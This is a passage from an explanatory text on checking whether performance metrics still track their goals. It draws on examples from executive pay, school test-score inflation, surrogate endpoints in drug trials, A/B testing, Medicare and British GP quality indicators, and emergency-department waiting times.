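| Same industry and size, 8 years | 0.30, then 0.07 | 0.01, then 0.10 | −0.32 |
| Same industry and size, 10 years | 0.27, then 0.08 | 0.06, then 0.11 | −0.24 |
| Same earlier correlation, 8 years | 0.23, then 0.01 | 0.24, then 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Same earlier correlation, 10 years | 0.26, then 0.05 | 0.26, then 0.14 | −0.09 (not significant) |

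When the controls are matched on correlation, regression to the mean accounts for about a quarter of the adopters' fall over eight years and more than half over ten. The remainder is evidence of distortion, but it comes from only 31 pairs of firms and is statistically significant only over eight years. Without the second control group, EVA would have looked considerably worse.

The evidence for gaming is weaker than it first appears. The adopters' covariance fell significantly relative to the controls' in all four comparisons, but between 77% and 86% of the difference came from a rise in the controls' covariance. The adopters' own fall was small and never significant at the 5% level. Among the controls matched on correlation, covariance more than doubled while correlation fell, which suggests that their profits or share prices had become more volatile. To conclude that executives gamed EVA,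 one has to assume that the adopters' covariance would otherwise have risen as much as the controls' did.

Nor was shareholder return a fully independent measure, since executives' own wealth depended increasingly on the share price over the same period.

Sloof and van Praag don't conclude that EVA is a bad metric, since it may be less distorted than any realistic alternative. Their test can't rank it against other measures or show how much value the distortion destroyed. They cite earlier work showing that firms with such schemes sold more assets and invested less, but it is hard to tell whether those firms were cutting waste or passing up good projects. A fall in correlation is a reason to investigate a metric, but to justify replacing it, a firm also needs to know that a better one is available.

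### When schools answer for their test scores

Education researchers make a simpler comparison by checking whether gains on a state test also appear on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a separate test that the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Many American states reward or penalise schools for their state test results, but schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP. Researchers can't easily compute a correlation as Courty and Marschke did, because NAEP doesn't report scores for individual pupils or schools. *Score inflation* is the part of a gain that exceeds the real improvement in what pupils know.

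In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made this comparison for Texas, where rapid gains had become known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to compare gains on the state test with those on the independent test. For reference, cutting class sizes in a well-known Tennessee study raised reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

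Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils on the state test, but on NAEP the groups' gains were almost the same. In fourth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were large (0.25 to 0.43) and well above the national trend, but the gains on the state test were much larger. The mathematics comparison is looser because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996. So pupils in Texas probably did learn more, though much less than the state's figures implied.

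Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort would lower NAEP scores in every year, so it shouldn't affect the gains much. Their reply holds only if effort stays about the same from year to year.

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how far the state's large gains represented real learning. One of their checks didn't need NAEP, because it relied on Kentucky's reuse of some questions from earlier years. If schools had coached pupils on those questions, the schools with the largest gains should do relatively badly on new ones. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, report that this was modestly true in three of four comparisons in mathematics but not in reading. They think the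 check probably understated the problem, because the new questions were similar enough to the old ones that coaching helped with both.

An independent measure can also have faults. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a low-stakes test, rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics could ask whether they rose only because the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher used the state's own high-stakes test to check, comparing the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken it, and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported.

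NAEP is also imprecise, since it typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026 draft), which covers 2009 to 2024, estimates that about half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends is error. A gap between the two tests in one state over two years may therefore mean very little. The pattern is much clearer when averaged across states, where gains on state tests exceed gains on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two earlier studies put the figure at 0.08. The reading gap in Texas works out at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

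State scores are still useful because nearly every pupil takes the state test, which makes its trends more precise than NAEP's. Reardon and colleagues find that an estimate based on state scores alone, corrected for the average bias, can sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP scores do. This only works if a state keeps its test unchanged, and states often change their tests. Between 2013 and 2015, only about one in six state trends was comparable from start to finish.

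### When the two tests cover different content

State tests follow each state's own curriculum, while NAEP follows a national consensus about what pupils should know. Pupils in Texas may therefore have made real progress in what Texas wanted them to learn but NAEP didn't cover. Klein and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and quote the testing expert Robert Linn's warning that diverging trends do not prove NAEP right and the state test misleading.

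In 2001 a panel advising the governing board of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) proposed that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could explain why the state gain was larger. Koretz and Béguin reject this argument because they think the panel confused the test with the skills it is meant to measure. When a state announces that its pupils are better at mathematics, it means mathematics in general, not just multiple-choice questions, so the announcement is wrong if the gain disappears when the format changes.

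Koretz and Béguin give the example of a book that prepared pupils for the Massachusetts test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, so the book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this can answer the test question without being able to use the theorem on a triangle with sides of 4 and 7. They call this *coaching*, and it makes the score misleading even as a measure of that one topic.

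With *reallocation*, teachers spend more time on topics that the test covers and less on topics that it omits. Pupils do improve on the tested topics, but the score is supposed to represent the whole subject and no longer does. The content objection is partly right here, since the two tests disagree because they cover different things. The gain counts as inflation if the state claims that pupils have become better at mathematics as a whole, but not if it claims progress only on the tested topics.

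Researchers need to decide which skills the state test score is meant to represent before they compare it with NAEP. If NAEP covers skills outside that goal, smaller gains on NAEP are weak evidence of whether the state test still measures the intended skills.

### Putting audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose building the comparison into the high-stakes test itself, which would avoid many of the problems of a separate test. Test designers would look for patterns that recur from year to year, partly by reading the preparation books, and write *audit questions* that avoid them. Some would cover neglected parts of the curriculum, and others would cover familiar material in an unfamiliar style, such as a Pythagoras question with an awkward answer. If pupils improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit questions, the scores are probably inflated. The same pupils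 answer both sets in one sitting, so differences in motivation or in who takes the test matter much less.

The main difficulty is deciding when to add the audit questions. Including them from the first year gives designers a baseline from before any coaching, but designers don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Teachers can also learn the audit questions, though rotating several sets reduces that risk.

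If designers wait a few years before writing audit questions, they can target the tricks that schools actually use, but they lose the baseline. To compare scores across years, test makers repeat some questions and treat better performance on them as evidence that pupils have improved. If the improvement comes from coaching instead, this procedure builds the inflation into the scale. A new audit question may then look hard either because it is hard or because coaching has made the other questions look easy. Designers can still check whether the gap between audit and ordinary questions is wider in schools with suspiciously rapid gains, but they can't work out how much inflation has built up overall. They could find out by giving both sets of questions to pupils in another state where the test carries no stakes, though schools there would have little reason to agree.

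In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had already documented inflation. The audit questions behaved as expected in many cases, even though the trials were severely biased against finding inflation. This is encouraging, but because inflation was already known to be present, the trials provide less evidence of how often such questions would raise a false alarm on a sound test.

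Koretz and Béguin also foresee a political obstacle to using audit questions. Teachers, schools and officials all want to report the largest possible gains, and in the short run the questions can only reduce those gains or leave them unchanged. Koretz and Béguin conclude that such a system needs either a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in higher scores.

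## Randomised trials that record both the metric and the outcome

The sales firm can also test its metric with an experiment. It picks half of its branches at random, trains their staff to handle complaints better, and records satisfaction and profit at every branch for a year. Suppose satisfaction rises by five points in the trained branches, but profit does no better there than elsewhere. A recession can't explain this, because it affects both groups. Rich districts may tend to have both satisfied clients and large orders, but that can't explain the result either, because random selection spreads those districts across both groups. The firm has learned that raising satisfaction in this way does not raise profit, however strongly the two correlate.

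A correlation can't show how changing the metric affects the goal, and in a before-and-after test such as Courty and Marschke's, something else may have changed at the same time. Randomisation separates the effect of the intervention from the effects of other changes. Medical researchers have relied on it for decades because a drug can improve a laboratory result and still kill the patient.

In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory measurement or physical sign used as a substitute for how patients feel, function or survive. Tumour shrinkage, for example, is used in place of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, describe a study of a drug to prevent prostate cancer that might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Using biopsy results instead cut the number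 to about a third.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these beats well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

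The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did so in patients with mild symptoms or none. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first gave everyone the drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. In 1,727 patients (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only people whose metric the drugs had already improved.

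The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial after an average of ten months, when 56 patients on the drugs had died, against 22 on placebo. The final count, which Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) also gives, was slightly higher:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
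| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

A second trial continued testing moricizine in patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped this trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The evidence against moricizine comes mainly from those two weeks. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on the drug and 42 on placebo during the long-term phase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

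The original correlation was real, since patients with more extra beats did die more often. The investigators never established why the drugs killed people. Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a surrogate can mislead. It may be a sign of the disease without being part of what kills the patient. The disease may do harm in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one the surrogate tracks. A treatment may also help in a way the surrogate doesn't measure, so that a good drug looks useless. Fleming and DeMets consider the most important problem to be that treatments can have effects unrelated to the disease.

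Whether lowering cholesterol also lowers mortality depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and other drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA now accepts a reduction in LDL cholesterol as a validated surrogate for a lower risk of cardiovascular events.

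### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate for an outcome is a variable for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the outcome". To make this something researchers can check, he gave two conditions. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In simplified notation (Prentice wrote the conditions for death rates over time), they are:

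- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

The equality means that two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats have the same chance of survival, whether that number is due to a drug or to luck. This did not hold for the arrhythmia drugs. They reduced extra heartbeats, which are a sign of danger, so if they had affected survival only through those heartbeats, deaths should have fallen, but they did not.

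The second condition is usually easy to verify, but the equality is not. Researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss such an effect. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the two conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two possible values, such as alive or dead.

### Association across patients and across trials

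*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended Prentice's proposals. Later work by Buyse and colleagues uses data from several trials and separates two kinds of evidence. Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues call these individual-level and trial-level validation in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*. Individual-level validation tests whether patients with a better surrogate have a better outcome, and trial-level validation tests whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

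Here are five invented trials of different drugs, all of which raise a blood marker that is higher in healthier people:

| Trial | Correlation between marker and survival across patients | Effect of the drug on the marker | Effect of the drug on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +2 points | +1 month |
| B | 0.78 | +4 points | −1 month |
| C | 0.83 | +6 points | +3 months |
| D | 0.79 | +8 points | +2 months |
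| E | 0.81 | +10 points | 0 months |

The marker predicts patients' survival well in all five trials, so doctors should use it to identify which patients are in danger. But across the trials, the correlation between the drugs' effects on the marker and their effects on survival is only 0.1, and the drug that raises the marker most has no effect on survival. Regulators should therefore ignore the marker when deciding which drug to approve.

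However, five trials are too few to prove this. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation lies entirely above 0.85, and invalid if it lies entirely below 0.70, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026). With five trials, an estimate of 0.1 has an interval from about −0.86 to 0.90, so the marker would count as uncertain. Even with an estimate of 0.95, the marker would need about 15 trials to count as highly reliable, and more if the individual trials were imprecise. Few metrics outside medicine have been tested in 15 randomised trials.

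### Approvals based on surrogates

Organisations sometimes have to act before this evidence exists, as the FDA does under its accelerated approval pathway. Since 1992 the agency has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, reviewed 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved in this way from 2012 to 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of these uses and had not shown it for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. A good result on the surrogate was therefore followed by a demonstrated survival benefit in slightly less than half of the 57 uses with survival results.

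The FDA's own decisions suggest a higher success rate. Of the Medicare patients who received these drugs early, 80% took them for a use that later gained regular approval, but only 45% for a use with a proven survival benefit. The gap arises partly because the confirming trials often rely on surrogates too, which leaves the metric's link to survival untested. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) reports that more than half of conversions to full approval were based on surrogates.

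A study by Ian Liu and colleagues found a similar gap. The FDA converted 63% of 46 accelerated cancer approvals to regular ones, although only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024). BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objected that failing to demonstrate a survival benefit is very different from showing that a drug doesn't work. The objection is fair, because a trial can miss a benefit if it is too small or if patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens. The true rate of clinical benefit could therefore be higher than 43%.

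Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to the drugs that worked gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life, so a success rate of about half does not mean that the FDA should have waited. Three of the 90 approvals account for 68% of the extra years.

### Archives of past A/B tests

Online companies have far more trials to learn from. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its product and the rest to the existing one. Most tests last days or weeks, so they rely on short-term metrics even when the company cares about a long-term outcome, such as whether subscribers stay for a year. With an archive of finished tests, the company can check whether a short-term metric correctly predicted which version would do better in the long term.

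*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes such a system at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For one archive of experiments, a panel of experts and the owner of each experiment judged whether the change had been good or bad for users. They drew on user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, because labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. They also did not treat Bing's adoption of a change as proof that it was good, since companies adopt changes for many other reasons. Analysts could then score any proposed metric by how often it moved significantly in the direction of the label.

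Some metrics rose when search results got worse. People made more searches, because they had to rephrase their questions, and they clicked on more advertisements. A team trying to increase searches per user could therefore have succeeded by damaging the search engine. Visits per user, which seems an obvious sign of satisfaction, had the lowest agreement score of the metrics compared because it rarely changed enough to detect during a test.

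Small changes to a metric's definition also affected how well it agreed with the labels. Bing measured how long users took to click on a result. When analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds, agreement tripled. In both cases where the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, the new version was right.

Bing's usual score can miss a metric that has lost its link to its purpose, because it counts how often the metric is right and ignores how often it is wrong. A metric that is right in 40 tests out of 100 and wrong in 35 would score higher than one that is right in 30 and never wrong. Dmitriev and Wu reply that such errors usually have known causes and that analysts can notice them from other metrics, but this works only if the other metrics are sound.

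### The surrogate index

Several short-term metrics together may predict the outcome better than any one of them. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining them into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether a redesign will keep subscribers for a year. In its old records, new subscribers are 2 percentage points more likely to stay for each extra hour they watch per week. If the redesign raises viewing by half an hour per week, the index predicts that retention will rise by 1 percentage point.

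The index is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], where S is the set of short-term metrics, X is what the company knew about each person beforehand, and Y is the long-term outcome. The estimated effect is the average of μ among people with the redesign minus its average among people without it. According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), this estimate requires three conditions. The company must have assigned the redesign at random, or as good as at random. The short-term metrics must satisfy Prentice's equality, so that the redesign affects retention only through them. The relationship between the metrics and retention in the old records must still hold among the people in the new test.

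According to *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), adding more short-term metrics makes Prentice's equality more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. People who love films watch more and also stay longer, whatever the design of the website. Some of the 2 points per hour comes from their love of films, and getting other people to watch more won't produce that part. Ignoring such causes leads companies to overestimate long-term effects, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). A change can even increase viewing while driving subscribers away, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

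A company can check its index by waiting for the long-term outcome and comparing the two. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked the method on a much larger set of experiments, at Netflix. It concluded that the index identifies enough of the worthwhile changes to make running many short tests better than running fewer, more reliable long ones, under assumptions it calls relatively reasonable.

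In practice, companies often use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on the experience of industry practitioners, describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company takes the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the result as the long-run effect on the same metric. This assumes that the effect persists in a known proportion, but it may fade if users were only curious about something new.

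### When both effects come from the same noisy test

A company can look at effects across its past tests, as medical researchers do across trials, instead of relying on individual users' records. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni et al., 2023) uses logged tests to choose the weights in a composite metric, so that it works as well as possible as the main measure in future tests.

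Correlating the estimated short-term effects in such an archive with the estimated long-term ones can be a badly misleading way to judge a metric, because each test measures both effects on the same people. If chance puts a few more film lovers in the group with the redesign, both viewing and retention look better there, even if the redesign did nothing. In the next test, chance may put more film lovers in the other group, and the redesign looks worse on both. Across hundreds of tests, these accidents make the two estimates rise and fall together, which brings back the correlation across individuals that randomisation was supposed to remove.

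Suppose that the true effects on viewing and retention each have a variance of 1 across tests, and that the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the correlation that the company would measure, both for a metric with no link to the goal and for one that is actively misleading:

| Size of each test | Variance of each error | Measured when the true correlation is 0 | Measured when the true correlation is −0.5 |
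|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 4 times larger | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 40 times larger | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.38 |

A harmful metric looks acceptable when the tests are small. Adding more small tests to the archive won't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. Small medical trials can mislead in the same way.

The company can estimate the shared error from how much individual users vary within each group, and subtract it. Or it can randomly split the users in every test into two halves, then estimate the effect on viewing from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The two estimates come from different people, so their errors are unrelated and only the true effects can make the estimates move together. But this loses precision. If its tests were as noisy as the small ones above, the company would need several thousand to estimate the covariance of the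 true effects with a standard error of 0.1.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) bases its decision rule on this covariance of true effects. The rule combines the proxy with the north star (the industry's term for a metric that directly measures business success) and gives the proxy more weight when its true effects track the north star's more closely. If the proxy is excellent and large tests are costly, the paper recommends running more, smaller tests. But the bias from shared errors is worst in small tests, so a company that follows this advice must correct for it more carefully when it next checks the proxy.

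### Delay, missing outcomes and new treatments

The arrhythmia trial took ten months to reveal a very large effect, and most trials take longer. In an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, half of the FDA's accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had fallen behind schedule. Adopting the metric also makes it harder to test, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without one. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it approves the drug.

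A trial also can't validate a metric against an outcome that nobody can record. Bing had no direct measure of whether users were better off, so its experts had to judge each case. A surrogate index has the same limitation, because the company can predict the long-term outcome only if someone has observed it in the past.

A metric may track the outcome under one treatment but not under another. Prentice's definition therefore makes a surrogate valid only for the treatments being compared. His example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Bad results can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's warning to patients with heart conditions that the trial never studied.

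This limitation matters most once the metric becomes a target. The sales firm's trial tested complaint training, and even if that training had raised both satisfaction and profit, the result would not show whether free products do the same. Each new way of raising the score is in effect a new treatment. Even a company with a large archive of A/B tests should therefore keep running some long ones, especially of the changes that raise the metric most.

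## Warning signs in a metric's own data

An organisation with dozens of metrics can't run a long trial or find an independent measure for each one, but it has their past scores. Those scores can show which metrics to investigate first, though they can't establish on their own that a metric still serves its goal. Analysts look for scores that have stopped varying, scores that pile up just past a threshold, and combinations of results that honest work would hardly ever produce. Each check relies on an assumption about what honest scores look like.

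### Scores that stop varying

In 1994 the management researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that performance measures become less useful over time. As people's scores converge, the measure stops separating good performers from bad ones. Meyer, in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, calls this the "use-it-and-lose-it principle". The data he examines include batting averages in baseball and emergency shutdowns at nuclear power plants.

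Meyer and Gupta identified four processes behind the decline, which van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise. All four could happen at the sales firm:

- *Positive learning*: staff get better at serving clients, until nearly everyone does it well.
- *Perverse learning*: staff learn what the survey covers and concentrate on that, or manipulate their scores.
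- *Selection*: the firm replaces its weakest staff with better ones, so fewer low scores remain.
- *Suppression*: people ignore differences in performance, for instance when a manager gives everybody the same rating to avoid arguments.

A metric's scores can look the same whether it has worked, through positive learning and selection, or failed, through perverse learning and suppression. Meyer (2003) points out in *The running down of performance measures* that improving a measure usually shrinks the differences in measured performance, whether or not the underlying performance has also improved.

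Even when scores converge because service has really improved, the metric becomes less useful for deciding whom to reward. Suppose a satisfaction score is the sum of service quality and luck, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for luck. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variation in scores between staff. If training brings the weaker staff up to standard, clients get better service, but the variance of quality might fall to 0.1. Quality would then account for only 29% of the variation, and differences in bonuses based on the score would mostly reflect luck.

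Anyone who concludes from a ceiling in the scores that the metric has done its job is assuming that the high scores are honest and that the service has reached its limit, not just the survey's scale.

### Retiring indicators in British general practice

British general practices earn part of their income through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that in 2010 paid them for their results on 134 indicators. The Department of Health wanted to replace indicators regularly, so it needed a way to choose which ones to drop. Researchers advising the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence proposed that officials should look at no fewer than five statistics for each indicator:

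- the average achievement rate, which is the percentage of eligible patients for whom a practice met the indicator
- the recent trend in that rate
- how much the rate varies between practices, and whether the variation is changing
- the average exception rate, and its trend
- how much the exception rate varies between practices, and whether that variation is changing

Exceptions are patients whom a practice leaves out of the calculation, for instance because they are extremely frail or can't take a particular drug. A practice can raise its achievement rate by excepting patients who are difficult to treat. If it controls the blood pressure of 60 patients out of 100, its rate is 60%. If it then excepts 25 of the other 40, the rate rises to 60 out of 75, or 80%, without any change in anyone's health.

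An indicator is a candidate for removal when achievement is high and flat, exceptions are rare, and both rates vary little between practices. What counts as "high" depends on the indicator, since controlling patients' cholesterol, for example, is much harder than measuring it. The researchers suggest setting the threshold at the rate that the top 10% of practices reached in the indicator's first year. They read scores that rose and then levelled off near the top as a sign that practices have reached a limit, and scores that never moved despite obvious room for improvement as a sign that the payment is too small for the work involved.

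For example, practices earned payments under one diabetes indicator for measuring a patient's blood pressure within the previous 15 months, and under another if the latest reading was no higher than 145/85.

| Statistic, 2007–08 | Blood pressure measured | Blood pressure controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Median achievement | 98.9% | 80% |
| Median exception rate | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Change since 2005–06 | Almost none | Moderate gains |
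| Decision for April 2011 | Remove | Keep |

Practices barely differed in how often they measured blood pressure. The middle half scored between 97.9% and 99.6%, which left almost no room for improvement on that indicator. About a tenth of practices had reached 90% or more on blood pressure control while excepting fewer than 2% of their patients. This shows that other practices could do better without leaving more people out, so the control indicator was still useful.

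Measuring blood pressure helps patients only if somebody acts on a high reading. The 99% score on the first indicator shows that practices recorded measurements for nearly everyone, but only the second indicator showed that about one patient in five still had high blood pressure. A practice that made up its readings would also have scored 99% on the first indicator.

A high exception rate may instead mean that doctors never thought the indicator clinically useful. The researchers therefore warn against retiring an indicator with many exceptions before finding out why doctors are leaving patients out. They give the example of an indicator for sending patients with newly diagnosed angina for an exercise test or to a specialist, which had both high achievement and high exceptions.

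The five statistics also can't show that medical knowledge has changed. The framework rewarded practices if patients taking lithium, which is toxic at high doses, had a safe blood level recorded within the past six months. Under guidance from 2006, doctors should normally check every three months, so a practice could do well on the indicator while checking half as often as advised. The researchers therefore use the statistics to find candidates and leave the final decision to people who know the context.

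### Medicare's test for "topped-out" measures

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has made the same idea a formal rule. Officials can remove a measure from its programme for adjusting hospital payments by quality when performance is "so high and unvarying" that they can no longer draw meaningful distinctions or see improvement. According to the May 2025 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a measure counts as "topped-out" only if performance at the 75th and 90th percentiles is statistically indistinguishable.

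CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) gives the full calculation for Medicare's dialysis programme. A measure has to meet two conditions:

- The 75th percentile is within two standard errors of the 90th. (For measures where low scores are good, the 25th and 10th percentiles take their place.)
- The *truncated coefficient of variation* is at most 0.10. This is the standard deviation divided by the mean, after dropping the most extreme scores.

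The first condition depends heavily on how many providers report. Standard errors shrink as the number of providers grows, so very small differences are detectable in a large programme. If scores are normally distributed, the 75th and 90th percentiles count as indistinguishable when there are about 30 providers or fewer, however widely the scores are spread. With more providers, a measure can meet this condition only if many of them have similar scores near the top.

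The British blood pressure indicator would probably fail this test on the first condition, although it is a very clear case of a ceiling. Its 75th percentile was 99.6%, and its 90th was 100% with almost no sampling error, because more than a fifth of practices scored exactly 100%. The 0.4-point gap between the two percentiles makes no difference to patients, but it is statistically distinguishable. The indicator easily passes the second condition, with a coefficient of about 0.01.

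Neither calculation takes into account whether scores are high. Suppose 25 dialysis centres average 50% on some measure, with a standard deviation of 4 points. They would normally meet both conditions, although every centre has plenty of room to improve. Officials therefore also need to look at the average, as the British researchers recommend.

A measure can also reach a ceiling because of who reports it. In the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), Medicare's programme for individual clinicians and their practices, a practice can choose any six of nearly 300 quality measures. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* notes that Medicare scores practices relative to one another, which gives them a strong incentive to be selective. According to Radiology Business' *New data raise concern about Medicare quality payment program, radiology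 experts say*, 137 of the 275 MIPS measures in a study covering 2017 to 2023 had topped out. But only about 7% of eligible physicians reported the median measure, and 11 measures were reported by more than half.

Suppose practices' true scores on a measure are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and only the best 7% report it. Every reported score is then above 96%, and the median is about 98%. AdvancedMD's *Potentially “Topped-Out” Measures for 2026* (2025), an article on a software vendor's site, lists a median of 95% or higher as one of the MIPS criteria for a topped-out measure. This measure would meet that criterion, even though the average across all practices is only 75%. Medicare can respond to a topped-out measure by capping its score at 7 points instead of 10, which would discourage practices from reporting a measure that most of them still need to improve on.

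### Bunching just past a threshold

Many metrics have a threshold, such as a pass mark or a maximum waiting time, that triggers a reward or penalty. People who can influence the results have the most to gain from changing those that just miss it. Analysts can therefore look for a surplus of results that just meet the threshold and a shortage of results that just miss it. The job-training agencies that held back unemployed trainees to meet their standard exactly would produce this pattern.

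To estimate the surplus, an analyst fits a smooth curve to the results well away from the threshold and extends it across the gap. Here is an invented example for a hospital that must move patients out of its emergency department within six hours:

| Time in department | Patients expected from the curve | Patients recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:40 to 5:50 | 190 | 210 | +20 |
| 5:50 to 6:00 | 180 | 415 | +235 |
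| 6:00 to 6:10 | 170 | 50 | −120 |
| 6:10 to 6:20 | 160 | 55 | −105 |
| 6:20 to 6:30 | 150 | 120 | −30 |

The surplus of 255 patients before the deadline matches the shortage after it. Most likely, the hospital recorded 255 patients as leaving within six hours who would otherwise have left slightly later. That is a little over half of the 480 patients it would have expected to leave in the half-hour after the deadline.

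The table can't show what happened to patients who were close to the limit. Staff may have hurried to find them beds, which was the purpose of the target, or they may have stopped the clock while the patients were still waiting. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) discusses research by Tim Tenbensel and colleagues that found widespread gaming of a similar six-hour target in at least four New Zealand health districts. Some hospitals discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name. Others stopped the clock for patients they had neither admitted nor discharged. The evidence included breaks in the distribution of waiting times. New Zealand had not tied formal payments to the target, so publicity and informal pressure on managers were apparently enough to cause the gaming.

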